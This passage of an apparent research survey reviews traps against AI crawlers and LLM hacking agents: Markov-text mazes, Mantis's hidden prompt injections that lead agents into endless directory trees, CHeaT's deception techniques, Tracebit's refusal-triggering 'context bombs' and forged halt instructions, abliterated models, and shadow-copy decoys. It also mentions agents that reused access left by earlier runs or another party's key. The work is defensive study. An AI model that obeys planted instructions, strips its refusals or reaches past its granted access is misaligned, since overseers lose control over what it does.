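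Nepenthes generates pages full of links that lead back to itself. Its developer, Aaron B, told 404 Media that a typical crawler has little logic and downloads every link it sees. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes how Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly and fills them with Markov text, in which a program chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous one in some source. A phrase may look normal, but the page as a whole makes no sense. The developer hopes that this text will damage any model trained on it. He has told users that crawlers get stuck for months, but he acknowledged to 404 Media that the crawlers are "massively scaled", and a crawler stuck in one maze can go on collecting pages everywhere else.

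Iocaine, a program by Gergely Nagy, has a similar maze but does not try to slow crawlers down. Its early documentation leaves any delay to the reverse proxy, the server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to the website. In current versions, the proxy checks every request with Iocaine. If the request seems to come from a person, the proxy serves the real page. If it seems to come from a crawler, Iocaine supplies a page of Markov text with about a dozen links.

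Nagy told Open Source Security (2026) that the links in the maze help Iocaine identify crawlers. Each link contains a string that appears nowhere outside the maze. Some crawlers work through real browsers on other people's computers, and a single request from one of these is hard to tell from a person's. But crawlers seem to share their lists of links. If an easily recognized crawler picks up a marked link and a normal-looking browser later requests it, Iocaine can treat the browser as a crawler too. The maze thus detects crawlers much as a canary key detects an intruder who steals it on one machine and tries it on another.

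The maze also uses the defender's computing resources. According to iocaine's documentation, generating a page takes roughly as much computation as serving an ordinary file. On Nagy's small rented server, iocaine was using about 26% of a processor to handle around 260 requests per second, 99% of them from bots. Each request takes little computation, but the number of requests can rise sharply. In one five-hour wave, bots requested marked links about 4,000 times per second. The server could answer only about 600 requests per second, and at one point 20,000 connections were waiting. It was offline for a few hours. Nagy recovered by having the proxy drop any request for a marked link without replying, which made the trap far simpler and greatly reduced the computation it needed.

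Nagy at first sent crawlers error messages. Some then returned in greater numbers and with better disguises, whereas crawlers that received garbage behaved somewhat better. Crawlers that identified themselves, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, did not usually increase in number after receiving errors, although they ignored requests to slow down. These are one operator's impressions, and the crawlers' owners may have changed their software for unrelated reasons.

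Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) gives the same reason for using a maze: blocking a bot prompts its operator to try something else. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and was seeing more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, just under 1% of its total. If a customer has turned on the feature, Cloudflare adds hidden links to the site's pages when it suspects a visitor of unauthorized crawling. These lead to pages that an LLM wrote in advance, which avoids the expense of generating text for each visit. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. Any visitor who goes four links deep is very likely a bot, and Cloudflare uses this information to improve its bot detection. The company says the maze wastes crawlers' resources but does not report how much, or how many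 bots it caught that other methods had missed.

The largest published record comes from *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026). Silvers built a website for a fictitious company, with a practically unlimited number of pages, and did not try to slow or block any visitors. In five months the site served a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses, so crawlers seldom fetched the same page twice. The table shows some of the busiest crawlers.

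| Crawler | Requests (millions) | Times it fetched robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 247.6 | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 | 244,916 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 | 137 |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 | 1 |
| Googlebot Mobile | 5.5 | 1 |

The companies had evidently not programmed their crawlers to abandon an endless site of worthless pages, at least not quickly. The robots.txt figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI's search crawler fetched the file 194,888 times, and GPTBot may have relied on those copies. Silvers also found that some subdomains, such as archives-1991 and archives-2007, each drew about ten million requests, and suspects that many bots treat a subdomain as a separate website with its own traffic limit.

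This probably cost the companies little. The site usually replied in about ten milliseconds, so their crawlers hardly had to wait. One logged request that Silvers shows returned about 23 kilobytes. If that is typical, the crawlers downloaded some 23 terabytes in all, which is little for companies of this size. Silvers had to send the same amount using donated computers and network capacity, and the Qwen crawler once overwhelmed the server. A maze that replies quickly may therefore burden a small site more than the company crawling it.

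Not all unwanted crawlers are malicious. Some index pages for search engines, and others fetch a page because a person has just asked an AI assistant about it. The second kind of traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). Even a company that collects training data against a site owner's wishes does not break into computers as a worm does. Crawlers are built to follow links, so a visit to a maze is much weaker evidence of bad intent than a login to a honeypot.

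A site can strengthen the evidence by disallowing the maze in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that the robots.txt on Nepenthes' public site excluded only the download directories, which left the maze open to well-behaved crawlers. More than a few operators disregard robots.txt, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research which found that crawlers comply less with stricter directives.

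### Records without a control group

A trap's logs are good evidence of contact, such as 54 connections reaching LaBrea, thousands of mail senders leaving after three seconds, or a crawler requesting 150 million useless pages. They cannot show what the attacker would have done without the trap, or what it did elsewhere in the meantime. Whether Markov text damages AI models is even harder to determine because, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out, AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or store.

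Better comparisons are possible. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested Iocaine by crawling a local copy and an ordinary static site with the same page size and number of links per page. Only the supply of new pages differed, so the test isolates the effect of an endless supply, although on the researchers' own crawler rather than a company's. eircom could have switched its tarpit on and off on randomly chosen days. It already had a measurement-only mode, which calculated the delays without imposing them, and ran it for about three months before the tarpit went live. Nagy could similarly send errors to some crawlers and garbage to others, chosen at random, and count how many in each group came back in disguise.

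Even without such tests, the traps' mechanisms show what each one depended on. LaBrea worked because Code Red tried addresses without knowing whether any machine used them, and let the operating system decide when to close the connection. Early mail tarpits relied on spam software that handled few connections and waited through slow replies. Once spam software began disconnecting early, spamd could recognize it by that behavior. Mazes work because a crawler benefits from following every new link and does not judge whether a page is worth reading before it collects the next one.

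An intruding LLM agent can use short timeouts and parallel connections, as later spam software did. Unlike a crawler, it may also recognize Markov text as nonsense, so a trap probably has to contain something that still looks useful after the agent has read it.

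## Laboratory trials of traps that stop or delay LLM agents

Since 2024, researchers have planted text that leads LLM agents into endless searches, convinces them there is nothing to attack, or makes the underlying model refuse to continue. These traps stopped most attacks in the laboratory. But the agents in the early trials were weak by the standards of late 2026, and the company behind the more recent trials sells decoys.

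### Mantis and the endless file tree

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that adds decoy services to a real server. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a web login page that looks vulnerable to a well-known attack on databases. Both weaknesses are common in capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practice hacking by breaking into a machine to find a secret string. LLMs learn about hacking partly from public material on these exercises, so Pasquini and colleagues expected agents to try such services first.

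The defense works in four steps.

1. The agent scans the server and picks the decoy.
2. It logs in or breaks in, which Mantis takes as a sign of malicious intent.
3. Mantis adds a prompt injection to the decoy's next reply. Formatting codes hide the text from a person at an ordinary terminal or browser, but the agent reads the raw reply.
4. The injection, worded as the next stage of the attack, sends the agent to a tarpit.

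This is the passive mode, while an active mode tries to take over the attacker's machine. In both modes, text that encouraged the agent to continue its attack worked better than the usual order to ignore previous instructions.

The tarpit is a file server with an endless directory tree. Whenever the agent opens a directory, Mantis generates new subdirectories with names that suggest backups or certificates, and repeats a message saying that the data the agent needs must be somewhere inside. The file server accepts few commands, so the agent cannot search the whole tree at once. Mantis can also list thousands of directories at each level to increase the agent's token costs.

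Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents against three practice machines, with ten runs for each setup and a limit of 30 rounds per run. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs without the Mantis defense, and in 5 of 150 when Mantis used the file-server decoy and the tarpit. In 143 of the defended runs, the agents stayed in the tarpit until the run ended.

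The machines were deliberately very easy. On two harder machines, the best agent failed in all ten attempts even without a defense, so a trap there could not have prevented anything. The easy machines make the comparison convincing, but Pasquini and colleagues did not test the decoys without the injections, so some of the drop in the agents' success may have come from giving them a more tempting target than the real one. They also write that agents would explore the tree indefinitely, but the trials were limited to 30 rounds and could not show this.

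The tarpit's cost to the operator depended on how the agent handled its memory. PentestGPTAuto, which puts its most recent results back into each prompt, cost the most to run as the directory listings grew. AutoPenAgent summarizes its history and HackingBuddyGPT cuts off text beyond a set length, so both were cheaper. An operator who summarizes or truncates an agent's history for other reasons can therefore also avoid much of the tarpit's cost.

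### Fifteen ways to mislead an agent

Prompt injection is only one kind of misleading text. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested 15 techniques and released CHeaT, a tool that plants them in files, web pages and the messages that services send. They group the techniques into six strategies: misleading the agent's perception, diverting its attention, luring it, corrupting the model's output, changing its role, and getting it to run code. The table sorts the techniques by the main weakness each one exploits, although most exploit more than one.

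| Weakness | Techniques |
|---|---|
| The agent believes text it finds | False claims that a system has no vulnerabilities; wrong version numbers; injected changes of role; harmful commands that seem useful, run on the attacker's machine or on the defender's |
| It prefers famous vulnerabilities and follows one lead to the end | Trails leading away from the target; lures too obvious for a skilled person; files that refer to each other in a circle; pointless password guessing |
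| It has limited memory | Floods of fake leads; very long outputs |
| It reads some characters differently from people | Text hidden from the model; canaries that show whether a person or a model copied them; rare tokens that make some models produce nonsense |
| Its safety training makes it refuse some requests | Text that triggers a refusal |

Small experiments showed some of these weaknesses. In one, PentestGPT, an LLM security-testing tool, was run on a file server where a promising directory contained 250 more, each nested inside the last. It went to the bottom in all 20 trials. In another, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the tool one obviously valuable task, using a verified login, and added irrelevant tasks to its list. By the time the list reached 10,000 tokens, the tool chose the valuable task only about 20% of the time. That task was still in its context, so a larger context window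 would not have helped.

In their main test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted 249 texts in 17 kinds of places, such as file names and login banners, and showed them to three agents running on four models. The techniques' average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But techniques based on false information counted as successful whenever that information, such as a false version number, entered the agent's notes, even though the agent could still break in by another route.

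A second test measured complete attacks. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 capture-the-flag machines three times without traps and three times with ten CHeaT traps in place. With the traps, it never found a way into any machine. It also never got into four of the machines without traps, so those four don't show whether the traps worked. On the other seven, it completed the break-in stage in 14 of 21 runs without traps and in none with them. This is a large effect, but the test covered only one agent, running on a model from 2024.

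Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then gave the attacker ways to avoid the traps. Describing the trap techniques in GPT-4o's instructions cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the model also rejected 94% of harmless text, which would leave it with almost nothing to attack. A majority vote among several detectors worked better for the attacker, which then rejected 25% of harmless text and fell for 14% of traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that this attacker would still have a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten traps. This assumes the ten encounters are independent, but an agent that sees through one planted note will probably see through similar ones.

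The paper concludes that none of these attackers was practical, but its figures for other models are less reassuring. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could consult excerpts from the paper, traps succeeded 49% of the time and the model rejected only 8% of harmless text. Newer models may well do better.

### Resistance to injected text

*Say Shibboleth* notes that both models and harnesses increasingly resist prompt injection. This is a serious problem for Mantis, whose tarpit works only if the agent follows a planted message. Ghifiardi avoided hidden instructions so that the canary defense would not depend on how a particular model responds to them.

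Only one of CHeaT's 15 techniques requires prompt injection, so the problems with injection matter less for the others. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried adding injection wording to them. This helped a few, such as the false claim that a machine has no vulnerabilities, but usually lowered the success rate because the model or its hosting service detected the attempted manipulation.

They also tested two simple protections against injection on GPT-4o. One reminds the model of its real task, and the other puts delimiters around outside text. With the reminder, the success rate of traps that used injection wording fell from 70% to 56%, while the rate for traps without such wording rose from 63% to 72%. The rise may be due to chance, but there is little reason to expect a fall, because a false version number is not an instruction and an intruder has to believe most of what it reads about a network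 in order to attack it.

Attackers could also filter what their agents read. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defense in which a second LLM removes injected instructions from text before the agent sees it. The second LLM can itself be vulnerable to injection. Injections succeeded 55% of the time against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1, but the same model could find and remove them when that was its only task.

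According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 other defenses against injection, and human testers got past every one. This is limited evidence that text planted in a honeypot would also get past them, because the testers could adapt their wording to each defense. Someone who plants text in a honeypot usually writes it in advance, without knowing which model or filter will read it, and may get only one try.

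### Triggering the model's refusals

Tracebit, which sells canaries, tested the weakness in the last row of the table. For *Context Bombs* (2026), it placed short texts on forbidden subjects in fake secrets in a cloud account. When an agent reads a secret, the canary raises its usual alert, and the text may also trigger the model's own refusals or its host's safety filters, either of which can end the attack. Texts about dangerous biology worked on Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies, texts in Chinese on subjects that are politically sensitive in China worked best.

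CHeaT included refusal triggers among its defenses a year before Tracebit, which believed that nobody had used them for defense before. In CHeaT's tests on GPT-4o, the triggers worked 33% of the time on their own and 71% of the time with injection wording. Tracebit also found that injection wording often helped, so this kind of trap partly depends on injection.

The main difficulty was dilution, because text that makes a model refuse in a short context often has no effect after tens of thousands of tokens of earlier work. Tracebit therefore tested many candidate texts on agents doing routine tasks in a small simulated account and kept the few that still worked.

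The company built an account on Amazon's cloud with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Agents running on five models started with a low-level login and instructions to explore fully and do as much as they could without destroying anything. Some of the 152 runs took place in an account without decoys, and the rest in the same account with one context bomb added. On average across the models, the share of runs that reached full administrator access fell from 57% without the bomb to 5% with it, and the share that completed any attack path fell from 91% to 15%. For Opus 4.8, the share that reached administrator access fell from 93% to zero. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any path still fell from 80% to 22%. Every run that completed a path in the account with the context bomb also set off the canary.

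Stopping the agent matters because an alert may leave defenders little time to react. According to Tracebit's newsletter, agents took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, which gave defenders about eight minutes to respond.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the text from that of the canary, because the baseline account had no canary. But an ordinary canary probably would not have stopped many of these agents. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, all 59 runs of ARTEX touched an ordinary canary, and in a later trial whose baseline included ordinary canaries, agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs.

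How long the effect will last is less clear. Tracebit published its texts for anyone to use, which also lets attackers filter them out. The company acknowledges that attackers will adapt.

A context bomb could also stop a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing texts aimed at models the company does not use, and argues that an agent fixing a fault will read only the secret it needs. It did not report how often legitimate agents came across the texts. This is worth measuring, because one agent used Ghifiardi's canary key instead of its own.

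### Models without refusals

Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs work only on models with safety guardrails, and expected more attackers to run models without any. Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it without a hosting company's filters. They can also use an abliterated version, whose weights someone has edited to make refusals less likely.

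Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports a September 2026 test of context bombs on Qwen3.8-27B and an abliterated version of it, which had been modified to remove its refusals. The original context bombs failed on both. Since they also failed on the unmodified model, the result does not show that abliteration defeats them, but it does show that a model with its refusals intact can continue after reading the text.

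A different text, which contained a forged instruction to halt, stopped both versions in initial tests. This answers Schneier's objection, but only by relying on prompt injection again. Such a trap works only if the model obeys instructions in the data it reads, and an attacker can choose a model or a filter that resists them. CHeaT's false information does not depend on the model refusing a task or obeying an instruction, so it is more likely to work against a model modified for attacks.

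Abliteration might also make a model worse at hacking. Across 82 runs in total, the original Qwen model gained administrator access in 20.5% of its runs and the abliterated versions in 2.3% of theirs. But the abliterated release also came with its own built-in instructions, and Tracebit says it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone because the setups differed.

### Nine traps against seven models

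Tracebit published a larger trial, *Making attacking agents pay*, in October 2026. It covers 773 runs with nine traps and seven models: OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Tracebit extended the term "context bomb" to any planted text or service that influences an agent's decisions. Each agent had two hours and a low-level login to a cloud account. Tracebit counted how many of nine objectives each agent reached, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining privileges.

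Most of the traps waste an agent's time. One offers encrypted material that takes work to crack, and another is a slow recovery service that keeps the agent waiting and retrying. A third is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions, and a fourth is a fake security report that labels real targets as canaries. Tracebit ran each trap about ten times on each model, and then all nine together. The baseline account already had ordinary canaries, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the added traps.

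| Measure | Canaries only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The cost figures exclude GPT-5.6 Cyber because its records were incomplete. Cost per objective rose 23-fold mostly because agents completed fewer objectives. The average cost of a run rose only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model. Astra's rose from $5.55 to $21.77, which would do little to discourage someone trying to break into a company. The traps are fixed and use no tokens of their own.

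Results also varied widely between models. With all nine traps in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in 40 runs. GLM reached at least one in 2 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and Astra in 8. The traps lengthened Astra's runs from 9 minutes to 81 on average and reduced the objectives it reached per run from 2.4 to 1.1. They therefore mainly delayed the model that resisted them best. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, which suggests the traps may become less effective as models improve.

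On four of the models, the fake report alone was almost as effective as all nine traps together. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in only 2 of 40 runs with just the report. Some agents believed the report's warning and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. This is the same disguise as in Carroll and Grosu's game, where the defender makes real systems look like honeypots, and it works on agents that are trying to be careful.

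However, Tracebit acknowledges that Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it, but does not explain why. A report that names the real targets may help an agent find them if it doesn't believe the warning. If so, planting one would help the most capable attackers.

The encryption trap increased GLM's average time to reach its first objective from 4 minutes at baseline to 31.2 minutes, but GLM reached an objective in all ten runs both with and without the trap. The delay of about 27 minutes is useful only if someone is watching for the canary's alert and can lock the agent out.

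An agent can also notice a trap and stay in it, so noticing protects the agent only if it then changes its plan. GLM identified a Tracebit decoy service as effectively endless after the service had produced 825 pages from the same six fragments. In another trap, the model wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere."

Average times to the first objective include only runs that reached one, so a trap that stopped all the slow runs would seem to speed the model up. GPT-5.6 Cyber failed in six of its ten runs with one of the traps, and its average excludes those six. Total running time can overstate the delay before an agent reaches an objective, because it includes time spent on decoys afterward.

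Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the hosting company or a technical failure. This avoids counting refusals as successes for deception, but it could bias the results if such endings were more common in one condition than the other. In an account of how it built its test range, Tracebit also reports that agents recognized its fake cloud account, found access left behind by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. It now starts every run in a fresh copy of the range, with a control for each model.

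The two-hour limit also favors the defender, because an agent still working through decoys after two hours counts as having failed, although a real operator could let it continue. Tracebit notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts in parallel, so it puts more weight on traps that make an agent give up its objective than on traps that slow it down.

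## Laboratory trials of decoys that draw LLM agents away from real targets

A decoy can also protect a system by giving an agent something else to attack. The agent keeps working and may believe it has succeeded, while the real system stays intact. Four studies from the second half of 2026 tested this idea. Decoys almost stopped break-ins on the real target in two of them and reduced break-ins only modestly in another. In the fourth, Ghifiardi compared decoys with ordinary hardening and found that the decoys prevented no additional break-ins. The studies differ in whether an agent could still reach the real target after meeting the decoy, and in what the researchers compared the decoys with.

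Two of the studies used the same practice targets, from *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of 40 web applications that each have a critical, publicly documented flaw. An agent succeeds if it does any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a secret file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator, and software inside the application checks whether it has. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent gets no description of the flaw and must find one itself. The best agents of early 2025 solved at most 13% of the tasks, even with a description. By February 2026, OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). That result was on the benchmark's original version, in which later audits found scoring problems. Agents have improved so quickly that the choice of model can affect a trial's result as much as the choice of decoy.

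### Building the decoy during the attack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentSnare* that fixed decoys hold strong agents' attention for only a few steps, because the agents check them and find nothing behind them. Their system puts a proxy in front of the application to add hints about a maintenance login. The login leads to a fake computer that starts almost empty, and the system fills it in as the agent explores.

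1. The agent runs a command, for example to open a configuration file.
2. If the file does not exist yet, a small language model drafts it. The model sees the agent's earlier commands and a list of everything the fake computer already contains.
3. Ordinary software checks the draft against the list and rejects anything that contradicts it or would leak a real secret.
4. The software adds the accepted contents to the list and answers later commands about them without the model.

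To train the small model, which has 4 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues had a larger LLM play the attacker. For each of the attacker's commands, they generated three decoys, simulated four possible next moves for each, and selected the one that best kept the attacker engaged.

The proxy passes requests on to the real application, which stays reachable throughout and still has a working flaw. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 15 CVE-Bench applications, with three runs per application and up to 200 tool calls per run. The table shows how many applications each model exploited in at least one run.

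| Attacker | No defense | 13 fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Cowrie, a widely used honeypot, imitates a Linux machine with scripted replies, while HoneyLLMd generates its replies with an LLM. Agents reached both through the same hints and fake login as AgentSnare, so the comparison covers only what happens after an agent logs in.

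The 13 fixed decoys made no difference. Wang and colleagues adapted them from CHeaT and Mantis, whose traps had stopped nearly every attack in earlier trials. The agents took no action on eight of the decoys and dropped the other five after one or two steps. The newer models may have been harder to fool, but the adapted decoys were probably also weaker than the originals. Wang and colleagues put them in web-page comments and similar text, whereas Mantis sent its injection only after an agent had broken into a decoy service.

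AgentSnare absorbed 49.9% of all tool calls, compared with 15.6% for Cowrie and 28.4% for HoneyLLMd. Agents submitted evidence when they reported completing an objective, and 648 of the 724 valid submissions (89.5%) relied on material from the decoy. An agent that has submitted a fake secret as the real one has little reason to keep attacking the real application. That may be why Opus 4.6, a strong attacker, went from 13 exploited applications to none, a drop that losing half its calls would hardly explain. However, a human operator who tried a stolen password on the real application would notice the mistake and could send the agent back. The limit of 200 calls also favors the defender, much as Tracebit's two-hour limit did.

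The evidence comes mostly from two of the four models. The other two, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3, exploited so few applications without a defense that a fall to zero could easily be chance. MiniMax M3 exploited one more application with HoneyLLMd than without it. GPT-5.4's result is surprisingly poor, since OpenAI's system card places it between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench. The harness, the call limit or the model's refusals may have held it back. In a further test, GPT-5.4 ran inside Rouxii, the agent that looks for signs of honeypots. It exploited three applications without a defense and none with AgentSnare, but this drop could also easily be chance.

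Another experiment tested which parts of AgentSnare reduce successful attacks. The attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited 6 of the 15 applications when they had no defense. It exploited 4 when GPT-6 Luna, a stronger commercial model, wrote the decoy's replies turn by turn without a list of established facts, and 1 when GPT-6 Luna had the list. When the small model wrote the replies with the list, the attacker exploited 3 applications before the model's special training and none after it. These counts are small, but they suggest that keeping a decoy from contradicting itself can matter more than having a better model write its replies.

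Anyone who logs in to the fake machine has revealed themselves as an intruder, and a defender could block them at that point. Wang and colleagues did not test blocking, so their trial does not show that keeping the agent busy protects the application better than blocking it.

### A decoy beside an easy flaw

In *AgentTrap*, a separate team led by Wang Yuelin found a much smaller effect (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026). The team built a web application with two endpoints (addresses that accept requests). One had a real flaw that exposed the database, and the other was a decoy that ordinary users would have no reason to visit. An agent could use either at any time.

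An LLM writes the decoy's replies, using the state of the real application to keep them plausible. The first replies reveal little, but if the agent persists, later ones contain increasingly strong signs of a weakness. Finally, the decoy requests an API key to try to get the agent to retrieve and send the one stored in its own environment.

The team tested eight attacking agents, each on two models, with three runs per combination. Without a defense, the agents stole the secret through the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%). That number fell to 44 when the decoy gave a fixed reply, 43 when it always asked for the key after three interactions, and 38 (79.2%) when AgentTrap adapted to the agent's behavior.

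Five of the eight break-ins that AgentTrap seems to have prevented involved two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Against AgentTrap, these two failed in all six runs and gave away an API key each time. For the other 14 combinations of agent and model, successful break-ins fell only from 41 to 38 out of 42 runs. The agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognized the decoy as an attempt to steal credentials. They took the real secret in 16 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without a defense.

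The real flaw was so easy to exploit that almost every agent succeeded when no defense was in place. An agent can therefore inspect the decoy, reject it and still exploit the real flaw, so a decoy that the agent is free to leave can do little to stop the attack.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Once the system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* decides that a client is an attacker, it sends all of that client's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, called the shadow. A working exploit then breaks into the shadow. The defense therefore does not rely on the agent preferring the decoy.

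This idea is more than twenty years old. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that sent suspicious requests to a version of the program with extra checks for attacks. That version shared its data with the original, so users whose requests were harmless still got the right answer. The system undid any changes made by an attack. The 2026 shadow has separate storage and a fake secret, which keeps the real data away from the attacker, but a customer mistaken for an attacker is left using a fake application.

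Before deployment, an LLM agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second LLM agent uses the list to plan decoy pages, fake endpoints and honeytokens. Neither agent is told which flaw the benchmark's creators intended attackers to exploit. During an attack, a router that runs ordinary code rather than an LLM assigns each client one of three states.

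- **Normal:** The client has done nothing unusual, and its requests go to the real application.
- **Suspect:** The client has sent something that looks like an attack, or has asked for many pages that do not exist. Its requests still go to the real application.
- **Confirmed:** The client has opened a decoy, used a honeytoken or sent an attack to one of the predicted places. That request and all later ones go to the shadow.

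A client never moves back to an earlier state, so it can reach the real target before confirmation but not afterward, as long as the router still recognizes the client.

The researchers ran three experiments and counted one run for each task and condition. ARTEX, the framework that criminals have used in real intrusions, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Defended runs lasted up to 25 minutes and undefended runs up to 20.

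| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without defense | Real target compromised with defense | Exploit worked on the shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The researchers developed the defense while watching Opus 4.8 attack the same 40 tasks, so the fall from 26 to 5 may overstate the defense's effect. The 20 new tasks are a fairer test because the researchers did not use them to design it. Of the nine missing ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench, two did not start and seven broke the rules by using a web tool, but none of those seven compromised the real target. ARTEX had succeeded without the defense on 30 of the tasks that also had a valid defended run. It succeeded on none of those 30 with the defense, which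 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

On the new tasks, ARTEX broke into 15 applications without the defense. With the defense it broke into 12, in each case the shadow rather than the real application. The defense therefore diverted most of the exploits to the shadow but left the real application as vulnerable as before. The drop from 15 to 12 could be chance, or the decoys may also have hindered ARTEX a little.

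The defense therefore depends on how soon the router confirms the attacker. Confirming ARTEX took a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, a few attack requests reached the real application before confirmation, but none succeeded. In another run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a page that did not exist, and the router confirmed it only after 133 seconds, when ARTEX opened a decoy. The five compromises by Opus 4.8 presumably also began before confirmation. In one of them, the grader found no successful exploit, but the agent had already received the real secret.

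An attacker who already knows the flaw would need much less time. The researchers' own exploits for the easiest new tasks take only two or three requests. Even the attacker's first request goes to the shadow if the planning agent has predicted the vulnerable place and the router recognizes the request as an attack. But the planning agent identified the vulnerable code in only 22 of the 39 CVE-Bench applications. The misses did no harm against ARTEX, which probed widely and soon touched something else that exposed it as an attacker, but a more direct attacker might not expose itself this way.

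Recognizing the client was also easier than it would be on a public website, because each attacker had its own channel to the application and the router did not have to group requests by client. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who changed identity would be treated as a normal client again. They also checked for false alarms with a harmless crawler, which the router never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs. However, the crawler only followed links and did not log in, search or upload files as customers do.

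The trials compared the defense with no defense at all. A router that refused all further requests from a confirmed client would have protected the real application at the same moment, without the need to run a copy. The shadow copy adds a chance to mislead the attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against the static defense and a second version, which had stricter routing and an LLM that added decoys during the attack. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had no working exploit and had simply been misled by a decoy. In five reports, it correctly identified one item as a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

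The second version let Opus 4.8 through once, compared with five times for the simpler version, but the difference could be due to chance. The simpler version never let ARTEX through, so the second could not improve on that result.

### Decoys compared with hardening

Ghifiardi asked what a decoy adds once a defender has fixed the weakness. In the 60-session trial, thefts occurred in all 20 sessions with the leaked key and in none after it was removed, whether or not a canary key replaced it. The canary's only added benefit was that it let the service cut off the agent, which happened in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the canary key but tried a different key, which the service didn't recognize and refused.

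None of the other three studies tested a repaired version of the target, so they show that their decoys worked better than doing nothing, but not better than an ordinary repair. This is a serious gap for a defender choosing where to spend time and money.

Ghifiardi's result could not show whether the canary prevents additional thefts, because hardening alone had already stopped every theft. Measuring that would require a second weakness that stayed open. An exploratory experiment by Ghifiardi came closer. A model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a service that still leaked its real key, with decoys beside the leak, including an old internal interface and a backup file containing a canary key. In one of the two sessions, the interface also produced endless pages of leads. The agent touched none of the decoys in either session. It read the real key and exported the records in six requests.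 These are only two sessions, but they agree with AgentTrap's results, in which most agents could also take the real route and did.

Detecting an attack can help prevent it if the response is quick enough. In a separate check on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi gave an attacking program a valid key, so that only an alert could stop it. When the program logged in to a honeypot, the service refused the key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement from a scripted test. In a trial with LLM agents, the service blocked three attackers 39 to 59 seconds after they received the bait, because they took that long to use it.

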